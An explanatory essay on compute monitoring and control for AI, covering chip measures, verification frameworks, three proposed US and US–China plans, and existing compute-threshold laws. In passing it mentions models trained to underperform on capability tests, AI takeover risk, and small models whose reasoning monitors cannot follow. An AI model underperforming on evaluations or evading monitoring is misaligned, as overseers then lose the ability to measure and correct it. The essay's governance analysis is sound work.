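# Compute monitoring and control for AI: what a working system would require and how its scope would be set

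## What compute monitoring and control means and what a proposal must decide

Compute monitoring and control (CMC) for artificial intelligence means keeping track of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems, checking what people use them for, and having the power to limit or stop some of those uses. "Compute" is the field's word for processing power. CMC is a descriptive label, not the name of a treaty, law or agency, and no country operates a full system. Parts of one exist. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, some governments have required developers to report very large training runs, and researchers have designed devices that would let an inspector see what a data centre is computing. Interest in combining these parts has grown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 more than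 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

The established term "compute governance" is broader than CMC. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use it for three things governments can do through chips: see who is building what, steer resources toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. CMC covers monitoring and enforcement but leaves out most of the steering. For example, a subsidy that gives universities cheap access to a supercomputer is compute governance but not CMC.

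### Chips, operations and units

An AI chip here means a data-centre processor built for AI work, as distinct from the chips in phones and home computers. It does simple arithmetic on decimal numbers on an enormous scale, and each step is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. People use the term for two easily confused quantities: the total arithmetic a job took, measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second. A small cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a week, so a limit on totals would apply to different people than a limit on cluster speed.

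Nvidia's H100 chip has become a unit for measuring computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, calculates a chip's power in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100s running at peak for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Real jobs fall well short of the peak; at a third of it, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵. The unit is convenient but rough, because it relies on one number from a specification sheet and ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which largely determine whether thousands of chips can work together as one machine.

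Training builds or changes a model, and a single training run uses more compute than any other job in AI. Inference runs the finished model to produce an answer. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes many more, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference. Leading developers also spend heavily on research experiments, which are not clearly training or inference.

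These distinctions affect what a rule can prevent. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of finished models cannot by themselves prevent the worst harms, because a stolen or published model can run on a few chips that nobody would notice. Training is easier to intervene in because it needs a great many chips at once. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that under a rule covering only training runs, a company barred from a large run can keep improving its algorithms through experiments. The unused improvements accumulate, and they could cause a sudden jump in capability once someone approves the run, or leak to a competitor in the meantime.

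### Why regulators look to chips

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The case for regulating compute starts from the large amount that the most capable systems require. The compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023. Sastry and colleagues add that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

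Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it requires industrial facilities. A leading cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and sits in a building the size of several football fields, which needs permits and a grid connection. Still, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. An observer who found the building would not know from that alone what runs inside it, or even whether the work is AI.

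Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and two users cannot occupy it at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Renting weakens control over compute because a developer who cannot buy chips can use somebody else's over the internet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies rented capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on where hardware is.

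The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of talent. But training compute is an input, and only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same amount, and some specialised models could be dangerous with very little.

Finally, the supply chain for the chips is concentrated. The UN board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and of advanced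 packaging (the step that joins memory and processor) in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A packaging plant is therefore a better place to count AI chips than a plant that makes silicon wafers, because most of the wafers go into other products.

This last property looks the least permanent of the four. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, as critics have long said, although others reply that China was building one anyway.

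### Monitoring is one power, control another

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the difference between monitoring and control. In the monitoring part of the proposal, AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among different uses, and an independent auditor verifies the figures. A sample disclosure shows 64% going to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Monitoring alone doesn't require the company to change anything. The control part moves compute away from capabilities research, whose share falls to 19% in the example, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

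Monitoring and control can exist separately. An export ban is control with little monitoring, because it blocks sales but reveals nothing about what happens to chips already sold. But a cap on research compute is worth little unless somebody can check it. Some hardware would do both, such as a chip that cannot run prohibited computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges hardware governance feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". There are also security risks. A faulty monitoring device may leak secrets, but one that can also halt computation gives whoever commands it power over a country's data centres. For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, keep verification separate from enforcement. Where one mechanism does both, they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

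### Three purposes, three systems

Suppose a country forbids its AI companies to use a new model internally until some weeks after they finish it. According to Lifland, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job is running the restricted model, that the company is not getting the same research done through a customer account, and that it has reported all its compute. This is demanding work, but the state can call witnesses, demand records and punish false reports, so auditors can start from the company's own records.

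Export controls mainly govern who has the chips, and only secondarily what they compute. The American rules of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. A regulator enforcing such a rule has authority over the seller but usually very little over the final holder, who may have bought through intermediaries. The regulator needs to know where chips end up, and it also needs some control over renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that cloud companies establish who their customers are, as banks must, which would close a loophole in the controls. Regulators could then set how much compute a customer gets, which is more precise than banning chip purchases.

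A limit agreed between rival states is harder than either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking how they are used. The suspected violator may be a government, so the other side cannot rely on that government's courts or auditors, and perhaps not on its chips. Neither side will hand over its models for inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that hardware for this setting would have to detect and respond to tampering, and that several countries would have to audit it for backdoors. Expert estimates of the prospects ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, a spread that mostly reflects how little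 anyone had built and tested by mid-2025.

Lifland and colleagues favour starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into an international system, though they grant that the two designs would differ. Some parts would probably carry over, such as the reporting categories and the practice of auditing data centres, but the legal compulsion that makes a domestic audit believable would not.

### What a verifier has to establish

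Baker and colleagues take their vocabulary from computer security. A prover is the party whose computing is under examination, whether a company or a state, and a verifier is the party that examines it. The process begins with declarations, in which organisations confidentially report the large clusters they own and what they run on them. The verifier then has four claims to check:

- The declared uses are accurate, meaning that the prover really did the training or inference it reported.
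- The declared uses obey the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as the release of a model that lacked a required approval.
- The known data centres have no large undeclared uses.
- No large hidden stock of chips exists, whether in one secret building or scattered over many.

If all four hold, no large violation can have occurred, because every large use was recorded and every recorded use was permitted. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The framework does not cover smaller activity, which spares ordinary computer users but also leaves out small deployments of powerful models.

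The structure has an uncomfortable consequence. A prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one check and will choose the weakest. If a verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about two in ten, and further spending on the first check does nothing to raise it. (A cheat might also spread small violations over several categories. Baker and colleagues' answer is to set the limit for each check lower than the overall one.)

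*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem in a similar way but treats new and existing chips separately. This is useful because, if inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part to fail as the size limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

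Neither framework is a complete proposal, and neither is presented as one. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that an agreement consists of rules, an institution to enforce them and technical mechanisms, but they analyse only the mechanisms. Baker and colleagues leave aside which organisations should do the verifying.

### The nine decisions

Anyone who wants to turn these ideas into a working system has nine things to settle.

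1. Purpose. A safety rule, an export ban and a treaty limit call for different evidence about different people, so this choice constrains all the others.

2. What to count. The candidates include chips, the speed of clusters and the operations in a training run. Home computers are the awkward case. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends leaving them out of Plan A, an international scheme from the AI Futures Project, on the ground that no government could secretly enlist 5–10% of the world's computers. The plan would think again if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level.

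3. Size limits. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four name an outright ceiling on training, and the highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

4. Who reports to whom. Owner and user are often different companies: OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes. The landlord knows the chips and the tenant knows the job. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer notifies a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company verifies the notice before it grants access.

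5. How to check reports. The options run from visits by inspectors to devices on a data centre's cables, and they differ in cost and in how much the prover must reveal.

6. What to stop, and on whose order. A proposal needs an answer for doubtful evidence as well as for proof. Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder that starts with a request for clarification and goes up to temporary pauses of whole clusters and partial penalties.

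7. Which countries and which existing chips to cover. A state outside the system can rent its data centres to anyone. Chips already in use may lack the features that a new rule demands of new ones, so somebody has to fit extra equipment, move them to monitored sites or accept the gap until they wear out.

8. How to protect secrets and liberties. The declarations in Baker and colleagues' framework would include the models themselves and data from their users. Sastry and colleagues warn that such information becomes a target for spies once a regulator holds it, and they would exclude small-scale computing from the start.

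9. How to revise the rules and how to end them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls for a mechanism to update any threshold. Baker and colleagues doubt that a limit on a specific amount of compute can hold indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve, and see verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities, and prepare defences, before they spread. The draft treaty would keep its limits until AI development can proceed without the risks it lists, which leaves open who has the authority to say that the day has come.

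## What the most complete written plans specify

Three plans written since late 2025 answer more of these nine questions than most proposals do. One would regulate American AI companies under American law. The other two are proposed agreements between the United States and China, one meant to stop AI development and the other to slow it. No government has adopted any of the three.

### Dividing a company's compute

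Lifland and colleagues wrote the domestic plan at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. They spent about a week on it and call it tentative. Its main rule would require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it makes public. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research, which covers training new models, running experiments and using AI systems as researchers. The group is confident that limits of this kind would be worth imposing once AI can fully automate programming, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

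A company could easily evade such a rule if it could label its work as it liked, so much of the plan is about labels. For example, a company might let an outside firm use its model to produce training data, then buy the data back to train its next model. The work would count toward the customer share. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything they keep from customers' use. Auditors with roughly the access of a privileged employee would check that the customer work is real.

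Safety research is harder to define, because most research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about the mixture than a regulator does. Lifland and colleagues would make the company publish the code and results from this part of its compute. A company that used it for capabilities research would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything will keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments, which makes the experiments less useful. The plan allows exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. It also starts the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raises it to 25% once the arrangement works. Even then, Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that the safety share would advance capabilities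 as much as using another 5% of compute directly for capabilities research.

If the government raises the customer share to 100%, the same rule becomes a pause. Training a new model and running the experiments along the way both take compute, and none is left when every working chip has to run existing models for customers. Any capacity that customers don't want has to stand idle. The company still earns money from its existing models. Auditing also gets simpler, because any use other than serving customers is a violation and nobody has to decide what counts as safety research. The pause leaves two gaps, because a company could generate and store training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Neither produces a new frontier model during the pause, but both would probably give the company a faster start afterwards. Lifland and colleagues see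 the full pause as a stopgap until auditors can enforce the finer division.

The 5% limit is a share of a company's compute, so a company that builds ten times as many data centres can do ten times as much capabilities research. The plan deals with this indirectly by having the government test companies' internal models, track their scores on a general capability index, and tighten the percentages if progress is too fast. Auditors would then also have to catch companies that train their models to do badly on the tests.

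The plan also describes two alternatives to dividing compute. Under one, companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Under the other, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that risk at perhaps 1% a month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues use 40% as an example of a threshold the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, though they call it enormously high. They prefer a well-run risk cap to compute shares because it would reward a company for doing safer research as well as for doing less. But they worry that a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it dislikes, and that nobody could prove the judgement was biased. Compute shares apply to every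 company alike, and a false figure is easier to expose.

The domestic plan can provide only a limited delay. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if American companies halted, Chinese companies would catch up in about a year. A longer delay would require China's agreement.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Superintelligence means AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty's four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe developers will otherwise build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend.

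The treaty's chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than a home internet connection), or if they work on a job together. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each would qualify. Governments would have to declare every site that holds such a cluster and open it to monitoring.

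A second set of limits applies to training and counts total FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs advance approval, and an international body monitors it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- For models that already existed when the treaty began, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

To get approval in the middle band, the developer has to show the international body all its training code and data, under supervision and with safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

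The limit on cluster size makes the limits on training harder to evade. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it is forbidden. The owner of a cluster just under the size limit could therefore secretly do some training that requires approval, but could hardly reach the forbidden level. That ceiling is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at a third of their peak speed would perform about fifty times as much computation as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and algorithms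 keep improving.

Each government would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate the clusters in its territory. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, with updates at least every 90 days. An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, which makes it harder to divert chips by reporting them as broken. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation makes the chips easier to inspect, and easier to disable if a government breaks the treaty.

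Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Factories where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Chip sales between members would usually be allowed, but sales of chip-making machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the treaty.

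The treaty's most unusual part would restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread over scattered small clusters, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after little more than four years, a training run too small to need approval would produce a model as capable as the largest run the treaty had allowed at the start. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years of progress at once, according to the same research. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. That looks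 much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

Two bodies would run the system. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would handle declarations, monitoring and technical rules, and any Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Technical Body's director could immediately change the training limits or the cluster size, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

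Under the draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the Council, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each founding member run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the technical body learns. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or destroy the hardware, and the article that allows this does not require the Council's approval.

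The plan does not assume that governments will accept all this at once. It would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add restrictions as political will grows. Consolidation could also happen in steps, with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared and centralised in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do so.

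Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. Verification might leak sensitive information. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Their case for a halt depends on the danger being as large as they believe, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects safety research to keep up, has little reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

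### Plan A

The third plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes from AI Futures Project, the same group as the first, and was published in July 2026. The group describes its year-by-year story as a recommendation for governments, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls the deal "trustless" in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). It has to hold even if each government expects the other to cheat whenever it can. As he describes it, the plan therefore starts with the chips. Chip factories and companies that buy chips must register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers need further permission to resell chips. Data centres must also register, and to pass inspection they must be very secure against cyber-attack.

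Both governments then move their chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", and each may send auditors to the other's. The plan estimates that a search could find 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors in the factories make sure that new chips also go to the licensed sites. Any data centre that trains AI has to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and there must be a way to prove that it is running the declared code. Equipment for that kind of proof would take one to two years to prepare. Eventually, either government could remotely halt any chip's work.

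Training continues under a ceiling on how capable models may be. The two governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, so neither gains by waiting for the other to slow down. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans for some years. They use systems at that level, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

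The plan bans training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, after 2030, because users can remove any safeguards built into them. Nobody would search for copies of older models. To keep power from collecting in one company, the plan makes developers publish their research, so that any firm with similar compute could build a comparable model. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less hopeful and points out that a government could pass the ban without requiring developers to publish.

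The plan has AI development continue despite the danger because it assumes the deal will not last. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using chips that inspectors missed might also succeed after somewhat more than a decade, and better technology will in time let smaller and smaller clusters train dangerous models. These are reasons to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

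The rising ceiling is also the vaguest part of the plan. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the scenario, objects that the scenario contains only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but gives no procedures for deciding what to permit. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic account, quotes the plan's description of how the two sides would handle research they dislike: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Two rivals in a dispute would need more than that. The draft treaty is less inviting, but it specifies who votes and what happens when the voters disagree.

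### The plans against the nine decisions

In the table, "Open" marks a point that a plan leaves unspecified or unsettled.

| Decision | US pacing plan | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Slow AI research at American companies for a limited time | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build, perhaps for decades | Develop superintelligence slowly, by about 2040, without a race |
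| 2. What to count | Shares of each company's compute. Open: the unit of account | Chips in a cluster, FLOP in a training run, research topics. Open: the exact definition of an AI chip | Chips, training runs and the capability of models |
| 3. Size limits | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety. Open: which companies the rule covers | 16 H100-equivalents; 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Open: all are first guesses | A rising capability ceiling. Open: how governments fix its level |
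| 4. Who reports to whom | Companies to auditors. Open: private or government auditors | Governments to the technical body, which informs the US and China | Factories, buyers and data centres to governments; training facts to the public |
| 5. How to check | Auditors inside the company, whistleblowers | Inspectors, cameras, power readings, repeat runs of reported work. Open: the mix of methods | Mutual audits and monitoring equipment still in development |
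| 6. What to stop, on whose order | Research beyond the permitted share, by US law. Open: penalties | Banned training and research; the Council can call for sanctions, and states may use force | Anything above the ceiling; either side can halt the other's chips. Open: how the two agree on bans |
| 7. Countries and existing chips | United States only; chips stay in place. Open: American companies' chips abroad | All countries if possible; clusters declared and consolidated in 120 days. Open: later Council members | US and China first, others by invitation; existing chips move to licensed sites |
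| 8. Secrets and liberties | Exceptions to publication. Open: customers' privacy if auditors monitor networks | Inspectors may not remove data; lighter access at military sites | Companies publish algorithms but keep their models; home computers exempt at first |
| 9. Revision and ending | Shares follow measured capability; the US speeds up if China is about to overtake it. Open: an end date | Emergency changes for thirty days. Open: the exact conditions for lifting the ban | The ceiling rises in stages, with a handover to trusted AI around 2040 |

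The domestic plan differs from the other two mainly because of trust. Because American law backs its auditors, it needs no search for hidden chips and no new equipment. Lifland and colleagues think the US could impose it with almost no preparation. They are less sure about the same rule between countries, because without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying.

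The two international plans assume the same level of distrust but set nearly opposite rules because their purposes differ. A treaty meant to hold for decades has to suppress better algorithms, since they would gradually make its training limits ineffective. Plan A has to last only until the safety work is done, so it can let researchers publish their results and then forbid companies to use the dangerous ones.

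Readers debated this choice in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan. One critic wanted heavy penalties for spreading new AI knowledge, arguing that an open research community will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make data-centre controls useless. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared such a discovery in secret. Each government could then use it without the other's knowledge, and the deal would be no safer. One of the scenario's authors added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic's point still counts against Plan A if such an algorithm is within reach, because publication would give it to everyone at once.

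The plans also differ on how capable AI may become before the controls begin. Scher and colleagues want to start early because inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model far more easily than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not substantially advance AI research, so the treaty could concentrate on training. That judgement now looks outdated. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's models clearly outperform people with the same time budget on the task of speeding up AI model training. A treaty signed today would need stronger checks on how people use existing models than the 2025 draft contains. Plan A deliberately allows systems as able as the best human researchers, so it depends even more on such checks.

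### Stored compute and the collapse of a deal

Tom Davidson of Forethought has raised the most serious objection to Plan A. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan holds back software progress while the number of chips keeps growing. If the deal failed, whoever controlled those chips could use them for capabilities research almost immediately.

In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better and better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times faster), and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). A cheating government could also use every forbidden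 algorithm immediately, because the plan requires their publication. Fear of this would weaken the deal while it lasted, since each side would be tempted to move first.

The figures are probably too high. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied on the forum LessWrong that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so extra compute cannot shrink a year of research to a day. But the original objection holds even with lower figures, because a breakdown that left governments two months to respond instead of a year would be bad enough.

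How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. For someone almost certain that an intelligence explosion would end in disaster, a faster one adds little risk. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

Plan A addresses this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one government broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres. Forethought's article gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new models elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take days, and the other government might decide not to strike.

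The last doubt is the most convincing. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here the same fear would protect a country that cheated, because a rival that destroyed its data centres would expect to lose its own. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the automated industry that could replace them, so the two countries together would lose most of their physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and the pressure against this step would be far greater.

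A plan could instead limit the chips themselves. Davidson's alternative is to ban new AI data centres and chip factories at first and let capability rise slowly through better software. In the discussion of the announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed a similar "Plan A*". The contributor thought that strict limits on the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own. One of the plan's authors accepted this as one of about five plans competitive with the published version.

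Limiting chips also has drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Developers short of compute might also turn to small models whose internal reasoning people cannot read, whereas a large model can reason in ordinary language that a monitor can follow. Davidson is unsure which path is safer but would begin by limiting chips, because governments can add data centres later much more easily than they can persuade anyone to destroy them. That order seems right even for someone who expects to need the additional compute eventually.

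The objection applies to the other two plans to different degrees. Under the domestic plan, a company could turn its customer-serving chips back to research as soon as the rule lapsed. Its authors accept this because they do not expect a purely American rule to last long and want the United States to be able to speed up if China is about to overtake it. The draft treaty restricts research and lets the Council cap yearly chip production, so fewer chips would accumulate. But it leaves existing chips in place so that people can go on using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would let a country break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

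### Who would build the missing tools

Both international plans depend on equipment that hardly anyone has built. Until that equipment exists, the draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Applied today, that rule might shut down a large part of the industry. IFP warns more generally that, without better verification, "pacing" development between countries could become a euphemism for a pause. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology.

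IFP proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and encourage companies that conduct such research to move compute and staff to customer services or safety work. It does not argue that governments should slow AI down now. An international version of the plan needs verification tools, and no organisation is responsible for making sure they are ready. IFP therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to be able to verify and by when, then pay technical teams to make it possible.

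It would also give them hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, which is more than most research groups can afford. IFP would hold a contest on these clusters in which teams would run real AI work under mock agreements and could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. This is a better test than a demonstration by the inventors, because both sides of a real agreement would have strong reasons to tamper with the equipment.

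The largest proposal is a fully verifiable data centre. Devices that work separately in a laboratory may still fail, or cost too much, when engineers combine them in a data centre that serves customers. The consortium would coordinate companies and nonprofit groups to build a pilot, and IFP expects to need several attempts to produce a complete design that others could copy. Intelligence agencies would then try to defeat it.

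## What reporting and export laws show about size limits and customer checks

The size limits in these plans are first guesses, but several governments have already put such limits into law. The European Union and some American states base theirs on the computation used in a training run, while American export controls are based on the computing power of the chips. All these rules are milder than the plans, and they depend heavily on what companies report about their own models, chips and customers.

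### Thresholds for training runs

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that total or learning that a run will pass it, and may argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

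California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning toward it. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), developers have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as a third state with a law on the most powerful models.

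The closest thing to CMC in American law was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Anyone with a cluster in one data centre that could reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak, also had to report its location and size.

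None of these rules forbids a training run of any size. Crossing the threshold only brings duties.

### Calculating a run's total

A developer can work out the total before training starts, which is the main attraction of a compute threshold. The standard estimate is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

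Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision), performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It would finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The same cluster would need almost five months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

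The formula gives the wrong result if someone enters the wrong number of parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model far above it.

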